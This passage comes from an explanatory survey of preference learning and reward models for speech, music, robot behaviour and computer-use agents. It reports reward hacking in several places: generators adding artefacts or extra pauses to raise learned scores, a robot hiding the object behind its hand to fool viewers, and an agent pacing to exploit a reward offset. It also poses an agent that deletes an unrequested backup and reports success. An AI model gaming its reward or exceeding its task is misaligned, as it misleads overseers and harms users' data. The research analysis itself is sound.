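Learned rewards for expression have also caused reward hacking. In *RRPO* (2025), listeners gave a generator trained on an emotion reward competitive ratings for emotion but found it much less natural than before that training. It had learned to add subtle artefacts that raised its score. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a reward model trained on experts who spoke slowly for older listeners. The generator trained on this reward added too many pauses and drew out its speech. The reward model gave two sets of generated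 speech scores of about 3.5 and 3.7, compared with 2.7 for real recordings, yet listeners gave the generator trained on this reward alone some of the lowest ratings.

*Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) combines both kinds of signal. If the character error rate is above a threshold, the reward is zero, so good style can't make up for garbled words, as with Arena's vetoes for images. Below that threshold, the reward is a style score based on a reference recording, minus a penalty for errors.

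Shin and colleagues instead had listeners choose the better reading in a few hundred pairs each round, then used DPO to train the generator on those choices while keeping it close to its current state. On recordings from Korean call centres, the resulting model had the highest Elo rating from human listeners, ahead of the GRPO version and strong commercial systems, with a competitive error rate. A few hundred choices per round can evidently be enough when the generator already gets most of the words right and listeners only have to judge the delivery.

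### Pairs from CLAP, listeners and experts

For sound effects and music, CLAP can supply preference pairs without any listeners. Two sound generators from 2024, Tango 2 and TangoFlux, used it this way. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied TangoFlux's procedure to music. The generator makes several clips for a prompt, CLAP scores how well each clip matches the prompt, and a program pairs a high-scoring clip with a low-scoring one. Training then combines the DPO loss with the ordinary flow-matching loss on the high-scoring clip. The flow-matching loss discourages the generator from getting worse at denoising that clip, which DPO alone allows.

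With 2,000 such pairs, the average CLAP similarity rose from 0.283 to 0.285. The same trained generator reached 0.300 with another random seed, so the pairs had no detectable effect. There may have been little left to gain, because an earlier stage had already trained the generator on its own best clips, selected partly by CLAP. Ranking clips by CLAP also can't teach the generator qualities that CLAP doesn't measure. Broukhim and colleagues point out that when a cat meows while a car drives by, the usual metrics miss the timing of the two sounds.

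For MusicRL, also from 2024, developers collected about 300,000 pairwise choices from users and have kept them private, according to Herremans and Roy's *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025). They trained one version on rewards for audio quality and matching the text, and another on a reward model fitted to the users' choices. People preferred both to the original generator, and liked a version that combined the two approaches most. Audio quality and text match explained only part of the users' choices.

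Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, used far fewer comparisons for their full-song generator but had music experts make them. They started from about 500 prompts, wrote four combinations of description and lyrics for each, and generated four songs per combination. The experts ranked each set of four songs for musicality, coherence, vocal performance, sound quality and match to the request. From each ranking, the researchers kept only the pair with the largest gap, which left about 2,000 pairs.

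After DPO on these pairs, the generator's scores rose on all five reported automatic measures. Its average on SongBench, which predicts ratings from 1 to 10, rose from 6.54 to 6.64, and a measure of how well the music matches its description rose from 0.416 to 0.447. The finished generator came fourth on a public leaderboard of blind votes, but the leaderboard didn't include the version before DPO, so we can't tell from the votes how much the experts' rankings contributed.

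### Four metrics that must agree

The conflicts between signals suggest another way to make pairs, which is to keep only those on which several metrics agree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Multi-Metric Preference Alignment for Generative Speech Restoration*, did this for programs that remove noise, echo and other damage from recordings. Their collection, GenSR-Pref, has about 80,000 pairs. In each, the winner scores higher on all four of these metrics:

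- NISQA, for overall listening quality
- DNSMOS, for distortion and background noise
- SpeechBERTScore, for whether the content survived
- speaker similarity, for whether the voice is still the same

In the DP²O-SR experiments on image enlargement, the reward was an average, so a gain in quality could offset a loss of fidelity. Requiring all four metrics to agree prevents this, but it discards many pairs. If the metrics were unrelated, they would all agree on only one pair in eight.

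The researchers compared it with pairs ranked by one metric at a time. These are the results for one of their three restoration programs.

| Pairs ranked by | DNSMOS, overall | NISQA | SpeechBERTScore | Speaker similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 3.294 | 4.556 | 0.788 | 0.894 |
| DNSMOS | 3.317 | 4.600 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| NISQA | 3.300 | 4.810 | 0.785 | 0.896 |
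| SpeechBERTScore | 3.291 | 4.612 | 0.804 | 0.901 |
| Speaker similarity | 3.285 | 4.577 | 0.792 | 0.901 |
| All four | 3.331 | 4.850 | 0.803 | 0.904 |

Three of the single-metric versions slightly lowered another metric. Requiring all four metrics to agree on a pair raised all four scores, and it produced a higher NISQA score than ranking by NISQA alone. One explanation is that a pair is less likely to be mislabelled when four imperfect metrics agree on it.

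The human test matters more than the metric scores, because the same metrics were used to choose the pairs and grade the results. For the first program, listeners preferred the trained version in 45.5% of comparisons and the original in 9.1%. The figures were 54.5% and 24.2% for the second program, and 36.4% and 21.2% for the third. The rest were ties. All these percentages are multiples of 1/33, so each test apparently had only 33 judgements. If so, the trained version's lead of 15 to 3 for the first program is unlikely to be chance, but its lead of 12 to 7 for the third easily could be.

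Zhang and colleagues also tried using the undamaged original recording, which no restoration can improve on, as the winner of every pair, but the program collapsed. Its restorations got worse even though it soon ranked almost every pair correctly and the gap between winners and losers grew enormously. They attribute this to the program learning to make everything except the original improbable. This weakness of DPO, described earlier, is most severe when the two sides of a pair are easy to tell apart.

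The pairs also worked best for the model that produced them. Training a flow-matching model on its own pairs raised its NISQA score from 4.18 to 4.65, but training it on pairs from a model that fills in masked parts of the sound raised the score only to 4.27. When that second model trained on the first one's pairs, its overall DNSMOS score fell from 3.31 to 3.23. This supports the concern that DPO on another model's outputs corrects the wrong faults.

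### TuneJury

Most of the human data behind MusicRL and StepAudio isn't public. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an open reward model for music, trained on 17,554 pairs from four public collections. Three of the collections contain direct comparisons. The fourth contains ratings by professional musicians, and the researchers paired songs whose ratings differed by at least half a point. The model passes the clip through two existing audio networks and the prompt through a text network. A small network with 2.8 million trained weights, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, then combines their features into one score.

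On 2,035 held-out pairs without ties, TuneJury picked the listeners' choice 70.9% of the time. Accuracy was 91% on the pairs made from ratings, where large differences in rating make the choice easy, and 67% on the largest collection of direct comparisons. It was about 46%, no better than guessing, when the score gap was at most 0.13, and about 97% when the gap was at least 2.64. A developer can therefore discard pairs with small score gaps and keep labels that are mostly right.

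To test the effect of optimisation, Kim and colleagues kept two generators' weights fixed and adjusted only the starting noise. They passed TuneJury's gradient back through all eight denoising steps and updated the noise five times. They then measured the distance between the generated clips and 706 real music tracks by grouping both sets by audio features and comparing the proportion of each set in each group.

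| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | CLAP similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TangoFlux, 100 prompts | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| SAO-small, 30 prompts | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |

TangoFlux's output moved closer to real music and to its prompts, while SAO-small's moved away from both. TangoFlux started with a much lower score, so it had more room for real improvement. The pattern was the same for images, where optimisation helped weak outputs and damaged good ones. However, 30 clips give only a rough estimate of the distance between collections. TuneJury and the distance measure also use features from the same audio network, which may have exaggerated TangoFlux's improvement. Nobody reported a controlled listening test, and music can differ from the reference tracks without being worse.

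Kim and colleagues argue that the generator's drift away from real music is evidence that TuneJury measures real preferences, because random noise wouldn't cause it. But a score consistently biased towards something irrelevant would also cause this drift.

Their work on the music challenge shows such a bias. TuneJury's scores partly reflected whether a clip contained singing. A generator that learned to produce clips for a requested score therefore added sounds resembling vocals to instrumental music when the request was for a high score. When the researchers removed the vocals from the training clips before scoring them, the Fréchet audio distance, an audio version of FID, fell from 0.515 to 0.337. (The reference set was instrumental, so it was bound to penalise anything like a voice.)

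### A rubric in place of a metric

A rubric can cover several qualities at once. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used audio-language models to score clips from 0 to 10 on seven qualities. They set the weights by hand, giving 25% to how well the clip matched the prompt and dividing the rest among melody, rhythm, structure, style, production and overall musicality.

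They tested the rubric on MusicGen-small. This model generates sound as a sequence of codes, much as a language model generates words, so DPO needs no approximation. The model made six clips for each prompt. A program ranked the clips, either by one automatic metric or by one judge's rubric score, and paired each of the top two with each of the bottom two. The table shows how much each score changed after DPO.

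| Clips ranked by | CLAP | SongEval | Audiobox-Aesthetics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAP | +0.013 | +0.051 | −0.187 |
| SongEval | +0.005 | +0.195 | −0.345 |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | −0.019 | −0.053 | +0.584 |
| Rubric, Music Flamingo | +0.006 | +0.010 | +0.035 |
| Rubric, Qwen2-Audio | +0.005 | +0.022 | +0.032 |
| Rubric, Qwen3-Omni | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.031 |

Training on any single metric raised that metric's score but lowered at least one other, while training on the rubrics raised all three. But the rubrics' gains were very small, and training on the CLAP ranking raised both CLAP and SongEval more than any rubric did. The rubrics may have avoided lowering any score partly because they changed the generator so little. The study also didn't test requiring all three metrics to agree, as in GenSR-Pref, so it doesn't show that a rubric is better than a combination of metrics.

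The rubric had much larger effects on ACE-Step, a flow-matching generator, when Wang and colleagues trained it with DiffusionNFT, but the effects depended on the judge. With Qwen3-Omni scoring each quality in a separate request, all three metrics rose, by 0.018, 0.106 and 0.339. Training on Qwen2-Audio's scores raised SongEval and Audiobox-Aesthetics even more but reduced CLAP similarity by between a quarter and a third, so the music became more polished but matched the prompt less closely. When Music Flamingo scored all seven qualities in one request, it gave all seven the same score on more than 98% of clips. Training on those scores lowered all three metrics, even though Music Flamingo's own scores rose for every quality.

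Direct measurement worked far better than the rubric for musical requests with a measurable answer, such as key, tempo and instruments. When a key-detection program rewarded clips in the requested key, their share rose from about 4%, which is chance for 24 keys, to about 13%. The rubric produced no improvement in key, because Qwen3-Omni couldn't distinguish the right key from a wrong one. For tempo, the rubric achieved about a quarter of the gain from direct measurement, and for instruments about a sixth.

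Wang and colleagues then played listeners 30-second clips from their best trained version of ACE-Step and from the untrained generator, in random order. Seven listeners made 52 judgements and preferred the trained version in 36 (69%). The 95% interval runs from 48% to 89%, which includes an even split. The researchers also report a sign test with $p = 0.008$ and conclude that the improvement is audible. But that test treats all 52 judgements as independent, whereas the interval allows for the same few people judging repeatedly, so the interval is the better guide. The protocol asked for at least ten pairs per listener, or at least 70 in total, so some listeners may have stopped early or some answers may be missing from the count. The result is encouraging, but a larger panel could still find no difference.

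### Listening takes time

A viewer can look back and forth between two pictures, but a listener has to remember the first clip while hearing the second. Comparing two 30-second clips takes at least a minute, so 300,000 comparisons would take at least 5,000 hours. The StepAudio experts had about 8,000 songs to rank, and hearing each one once would take about 400 hours at three minutes a song. This helps explain why developers of sound generators rely so much on computed labels.

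Loudness can also affect the choice, so the leaderboard that tested StepAudio adjusts all tracks to a similar level before playing them. For finer comparisons, a method called MUSHRA lets listeners compare several versions at once, with the original and a deliberately poor version hidden among them. A listener who rates the hidden original badly probably isn't hearing the differences. Newly generated music has no original, so this check can't be used for it.

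Music also develops over different lengths of time. Herremans and Roy distinguish rhythm, which plays out within seconds, from phrases and from the form of a whole piece, which can take minutes or hours. A 30-second clip can reveal a clumsy rhythm but not a missing final chorus. Scoring longer clips wouldn't necessarily help. For example, one of TuneJury's two audio networks supplies features averaged over the whole clip, which loses much of the information about how the music develops.

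Listeners may also want different things from the same prompt. Herremans and Roy give the example of "upbeat workout music", which could mean retro guitar solos or techno. If listeners split evenly between a clip of each, the two clips get the same score, as they would if nobody could tell them apart.

Experts can also agree with one another more than with the public. Two of TuneJury's developers judged 30 pairs from a public voting site without seeing the results. They agreed with each other on 26 pairs, but one agreed with the recorded votes on only 19 and the other on 21. This small sample is weak evidence that a reward model trained on experts' rankings, like those for StepAudio, could favour different music from one trained on public votes.

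## Behaviour: comparing actions by return or by regret

A viewer can judge a picture on its own, but judging behaviour can also involve the situation it started from and what it leads to. Suppose one clip shows a robot struggling up from the floor, and another shows a robot that walks briskly and then starts to topple. The second robot covers more ground and spends longer on its feet, but the first makes better use of its situation. Which clip is preferred depends on whether the comparison considers what happens during each clip, where each robot started, or what its actions lead to.

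This problem is hard to avoid with agents. Two images usually come from the same prompt, but two trajectory segments usually start in different states because they come from different moments in the agent's practice. Reinforcement learning describes a task with a reward $r$, a number for each step. A segment's return is the sum of its rewards, and the agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

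### Two-second clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the reward, using only people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. Earlier researchers had used such comparisons on simpler tasks. They made the approach work with deep neural networks, and chatbot developers later adopted it.

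Three processes run at once. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise a predicted reward $\hat r$. Meanwhile, a program cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks one, declares a tie or declines to compare them. A reward model learns from all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the predicted return as the score:

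$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \hat r(o_t, a_t)\right),$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and the action at step $t$.

People choose between clips and don't score individual steps. The reward model gradually learns which moments decided their choices, because a movement that keeps appearing in winning clips acquires a high reward. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the choices, and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, so the predicted probability that a person prefers a given clip never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in return.

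On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. Agents trained on human choices usually did only slightly worse than those trained on error-free choices computed from that reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human choices for each, the agents improved substantially on most games but often did worse than with ordinary training. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

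The method also taught behaviour that had no existing reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to collect. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers needed two hours to write a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant. The results from human choices are less certain than those from computed choices, because each comes from a single run. For the backflip and two of the eight robot tasks, the researchers made the choices themselves.

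The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and the rallies repeated endlessly. Human error wasn't the cause, because a formula picked the preferred behaviour in each comparison. Training had moved the agents away from the behaviour in the early comparisons, just as it moves image generators away from the pictures people voted on. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely prevented the problem.

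### Choices computed from a known reward

In the method above, people supply the choices and a program infers the reward. Many later experiments instead start with a reward written by the researcher. A program called a simulated teacher uses this reward to compute which segment should win, and the learning algorithm receives the choices but not the reward. Both procedures produce a dataset of "preferences", but only human choices contain information about people.

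Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, offer a standard set of simulated teachers, because testing many algorithms with real people would take too long. Most of the teachers have one built-in departure from perfect choice:

| Teacher | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher return |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
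| Mistake | Picks like the oracle but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both segments have a low return |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight |

The myopic teacher weights each step 10% less than the one after it, so a step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both performed fairly well when the choices were correct but often poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. The same error rate did little harm in the Pref-GRPO experiment on images, which used every picture in several comparisons.

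A simulated teacher is useful for measuring how many comparisons an algorithm needs and how well it tolerates a specified error. Since the researcher knows the reward, the agent's true return is an exact test of success. But simulated teachers can't show which errors people make. Every teacher in the table also bases its preferences on return, so an algorithm's assumption that people compare returns is true of these teachers by construction, or nearly so. Good results with them therefore don't show that people compare returns.

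Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between clips of the driving game Enduro, in which the agent has to pass other cars but rarely manages to by random exploration. People tended to favour clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing a car. Agents trained on these choices did better than agents trained with a comparable algorithm on the game's own reward. Christiano and colleagues describe this as people shaping the reward, but another explanation is that people were not comparing returns at all.

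### Two steps forward or two steps back

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, a segment $A$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$ has

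$$\text{return}(A) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_t, \qquad \text{regret}(A) = V^*(s_0) - \left(\text{return}(A) + V^*(s_k)\right).$$

The regret is the best total available at the start, minus what the agent collected and the best it can still collect. Both quantities give a preference function through the same logistic formula:

$$P_{\text{return}}(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{return}(A) - \text{return}(B)\big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big).$$

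Suppose an agent is in a corridor, five steps from a goal, and loses one point for every step. The best possible total is −5. In one segment the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return during the segment | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the end state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

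The returns are equal, so the return model predicts that people choose each segment half the time. The regret model predicts that they choose the first segment with probability $\sigma(4)$, or about 98%. The same difference appears in any task whose reward comes mostly at the end, such as chess or football. The two models agree when actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and run until the task is over, because no later rewards remain.

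When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues define regret by the quality of each decision. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The optimal advantage is $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win therefore has a high return but positive regret, because a ticket costs more than it pays on average.

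### Which choices reveal the goal

Knox and colleagues then asked which kind of choice would be more informative, regardless of how people actually choose. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all possible segments of some length always lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments tie for first in the ranking. Together they show which actions are optimal in every state.

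The return model can fail this test. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a score, which is harmless when ranking pictures made from one prompt. But if an agent can end its task early, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes what it should do. In the corridor, adding two points per step makes each step earn one point instead of costing one, so the agent should now stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Yet the difference in return between any two segments of equal length stays the same, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two rewards.

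Return-based choices can also hide how much a gamble is worth. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one loses 10 or wins 11 with equal probability. The risky action is better by half a point on average. If the prize were 9, it would be worse by half a point. A teacher that always picks the higher return ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases: the win, the safe result, the loss. (Random variation in the choices would help here, because larger gaps would produce more lopsided votes.)

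A teacher that compares regret gives different answers in the two cases, but some are strange. With a prize of 11, it must prefer the risky action to the safe one even in a clip where the gamble lost 10 points. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or the wording of the question could influence which they judge.

To test how much this matters with limited data, they created 100 random grid worlds with predictable moves. In each world, one simulated teacher chose between three-step segments by return and another chose by regret. For each teacher, a learner that assumed the same model tried to recover the reward from the choices. Learning from regret produced nearly optimal behaviour in more of the worlds than learning from return did, at every dataset size and with or without noise in the choices. Because the teachers were simulated,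 these results apply to people only to the extent that people choose by regret.

### A delivery van and some sheep

For the human test, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to play a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination was worth 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks added or subtracted smaller sums. Workers controlled the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed workers who scored poorly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

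On held-out answers, the average loss, $-\log P$ of the recorded choice, was 0.62 for the return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The return model typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%. Answers of "same" count half for each side, which keeps both figures close to 50%. The regret model described people's choices better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. In two groups of pairs with the same difference in return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

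The choice of model mattered less for the final behaviour. Both models always led to nearly optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with roughly 90 or fewer. However, the researchers selected some of the pairs specifically to improve the return model's results, and without those pairs it did worse than random driving.

These results may not apply elsewhere. The workers knew the exact value of everything in the game, whereas a person watching a robot has only a general idea of the task. The moves involved no chance, so the answers don't show how people would judge the unlucky gamble. Regret also depends on people recognising good actions, which is less likely when the agent knows more than they do.

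*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people choose by regret but developers still fit the return formula. The model then learns the optimal advantage, which the developers then use as a reward. In the corridor, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, and an agent trained on these numbers still walks to the goal. This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues' method worked as well as it did. But the unknown constant is still a danger. If the fit adds 1.5 to every step, a step back followed by a step forward earns one point in total, so the agent gains most by pacing back and forth forever.

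### Learning the policy without a reward

Using regret directly takes a lot of computation, because calculating it for any candidate reward requires finding the best possible behaviour under that reward. Knox and colleagues used an approximation and a reward with only six features. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the calculation by learning the policy directly.

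They start from a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the agent for acting unpredictably, with a weight $\alpha$. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, and so

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

Regret is minus the sum of these advantages. Hejna and colleagues insert the right-hand side into the regret model, with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. If $A$ is the preferred segment and $B$ the other, the loss is

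$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_{t \in A} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{t \in B} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in the others. It needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both start from the same state.

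The method shares a weakness with Diffusion-DPO because its loss also depends only on the difference between the two segments' sums. With a limited dataset, a policy can reach a low loss while giving high probability to actions that appear in no segment. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the sum for the losing segment by a number below one, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

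Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with choices from a simulated teacher that compared segments by regret. The main baseline, P-IQL, learned a reward from the same choices and then a policy from the reward. With one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the simulator's state, contrastive preference learning did better on five of the six tasks. When the policies had to work from camera images, the two methods performed about equally well, but contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours and P-IQL in 16.5. The teacher chose by regret, as the method assumes, so these results show that the method works when that assumption is true.

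A smaller test used 100 or 500 human choices for each dataset. The table gives the scores of the resulting walking and hopping robots (higher is better). Preference Transformer is another method that learns a reward first.

| Robot and recorded behaviour | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive preference learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, partly expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, from early training | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
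| Hopper, partly expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, from early training | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Contrastive preference learning was clearly best on one dataset and far behind on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the choices in the second dataset may not have followed regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. If so, that person was acting much like a simulated teacher, and the table gives little evidence about how people choose spontaneously. The test also required an extra model to predict choices between whole segments, because there were too few human choices to use alone.

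Later work has kept the regret model. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows Knox and colleagues' suggestion to influence how people choose, so that their choices fit the model a developer plans to use. This could make the choices more informative, but also weaker evidence of what people prefer when left alone.

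### A hand in front of the camera

Return and regret both depend on the true state of the world, but a person comparing clips sees only images. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces from their robot tasks because viewers can't see force. Other things viewers can't see are harder to anticipate. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object.

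This is reward hacking, although a reward model could have predicted the human choices perfectly. The people watching preferred clips that looked like successful grasps, and the policy learned to produce such clips. More choices from the same angle would only have reinforced the habit. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped viewers judge depth. (Judges of computer-using agents can have a similar problem when they see only part of what an agent did, as the next section explains.)

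A program that compares images has the same limitation and adds its own errors. The simplest such reward is the similarity CLIP computes between a camera image and a written description of the task. *Preference VLM* (2025) shows that this reward only loosely follows an expert's progress on a manipulation task, and concludes that models like CLIP need further training on human feedback.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, used general vision-language models to compare frames instead. Given two frames from the agent's experience, the model describes and compares them, then picks the one closer to the goal, such as an open drawer, or gives no preference. A reward model learns from these choices, and the agent trains on its reward. In seven simulated tasks, this worked better than using CLIP similarity or prompting the same vision-language model for a score from 0 to 1. It matched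 training on error-free choices on all but the cloth-folding task.

Wang and colleagues checked the frame comparisons against the progress recorded by the simulator. The models gave more right answers than wrong ones on every task, but they made more errors and abstained more often when two frames showed similar progress. The learned reward was also noisy. It rose and fell repeatedly during a successful attempt, and in a task where the robot sweeps a cube into a hole, it wasn't highest at the point of greatest progress.

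Training on the model's choices still beat training on error-free ones in that sweeping task. Wang and colleagues say this is likely because the simulator's official reward includes points for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. A simulated teacher based on that reward would also favour grasping, so its "error-free" choices can be wrong for the task.

The experiments also had favourable conditions. Gemini-Pro performed poorly on cloth folding, so the researchers used GPT-4V for that task. In the three robot-arm tasks, they made the robot invisible in the images so that the model would attend to the object. This kept the robot's hand from blocking the view, but it also meant the model couldn't check how the robot was holding something. A single frame also can't show whether a half-open drawer is opening or closing, which is the difference that regret measures.

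Newer reward models for robots take video as input. *Robometer* (2026) presents one trained on progress labels and on comparisons between whole trajectories. Some comparisons pair a failed attempt with a successful one. Others pair a successful recording with a copy in which a program has reversed part of the video, so that the robot seems to undo its work. These edited pairs need no human judgement, but, as with the constructed pairs for generated video, the model may learn only to detect the edit.

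General models still make obvious mistakes on such videos. *RoboReward* (2026) gives three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. It also gave 5 out of 5 when the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to place it on. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the model is wrong. An agent trained on rewards like these can learn to favour failed attempts over successful ones.

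The wording of the task can cause errors too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines vision-language reward models that score the same trajectory differently after someone paraphrases the instruction. The robot's actions and goal stay the same, so its return and regret do too, and the difference in reward comes entirely from the reward model.

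## Software agents: judging a whole run

A software agent carries out tasks on a computer, either by clicking and typing as a person would or by calling other programs. Suppose two agents are both asked to export a report to a shared folder, but the disk is full. One deletes an old backup that nobody had mentioned, exports the report and says it has finished. The other stops and explains why it can't save the report.

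These runs need three separate judgments: whether the agent completed the task, whether each step was sound, and which run was better overall. A program that checks whether the report is in the folder passes the run with the deletion and fails the other. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a test of models that judge agents, also fails any run that causes an unrequested change somebody would have to fix, so both runs fail under its rule.

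*CUARewardBench* counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the run succeeds. Like regret, this label accounts for an action's consequences, but it depends on how success is defined. Deleting the backup was the best step in the run if success requires only the report, but it made the run fail if success also requires keeping the backup.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a yes-or-no outcome and a separate process score, which is the share of available rubric points the run earned. The agent doesn't lose process points for obstacles beyond its control, such as a login page when it has no password, but it does lose them for giving up after one failed attempt. An unrequested side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, and it lowers the process score according to its severity.

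| Verdict | Deletes the backup and exports | Stops and explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program that looks for the report | Pass | Fail |
| Outcome, counting side effects | Fail | Fail |
| Process score | Lower, depending on the harm | High if no permitted way to save was left |

The strict outcome is a tie, so the pairwise verdict depends on facts such as whether another copy of the backup exists and how urgent the report was. A training program rarely has those facts. Without them, the run that stopped is the better one to reward, because the user can free some space and ask again, whereas a deleted backup may be gone for good. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for in coding tasks, although this remained rare.

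### What a judge gets from screenshots

The judges in *CUARewardBench* are vision-language models that receive the instruction and a screenshot from each step. The 272 runs come from seven agents working in ordinary desktop programs such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice. People labelled every run, and also 346 steps chosen for being either useful but not obvious, or harmful but reasonable-looking. The table gives each judge's accuracy with the better of two prompts. (SE-WSM had only one.)

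| Judge | Whole runs | Selected steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 62.1% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 75.4% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| GLM-4.5V | 82.0% | 67.9% |
| GUI-OWL, 7 billion | 69.9% | 63.3% |
| GUI-OWL, 32 billion | 73.2% | 61.6% |
| SE-WSM, 7 billion | 54.8% | 54.9% |

A judge that approved everything would score 51% on runs and 53% on steps. GUI-OWL is Qwen2.5-VL with further training to operate computers, which made the small model a better judge but the larger one a worse judge, apparently because the larger one then reasoned more briefly. SE-WSM was the only model trained specifically to judge such runs, but its training data covered just 43 tasks, all in Chrome.

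Step accuracy depends heavily on which steps are in the test. *CUARewardBench* deliberately includes deceptive ones. *SeekJudge* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which people labelled about 5,000 steps and marked only about 500 as errors, so a judge that approved every step would be about 90% accurate.

The team examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors in judging whole runs. In 19 the reasoning went wrong, as when the judge first found that the agent had correctly changed a decimal separator and then reached the opposite conclusion. In 16 it misread a screenshot, for example by missing that the last few characters of a line had no strike-through. Nine errors came from misunderstanding actions, and eight from gaps in its knowledge of the software. In one of these, the agent had to enlarge the text on the screen but magnified the whole screen instead, and the judge treated the two settings as the same.

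The remaining error had a different cause. An agent had correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB in GIMP, but no screenshot showed the file size. A better vision model wouldn't help, but a program could read the size directly.

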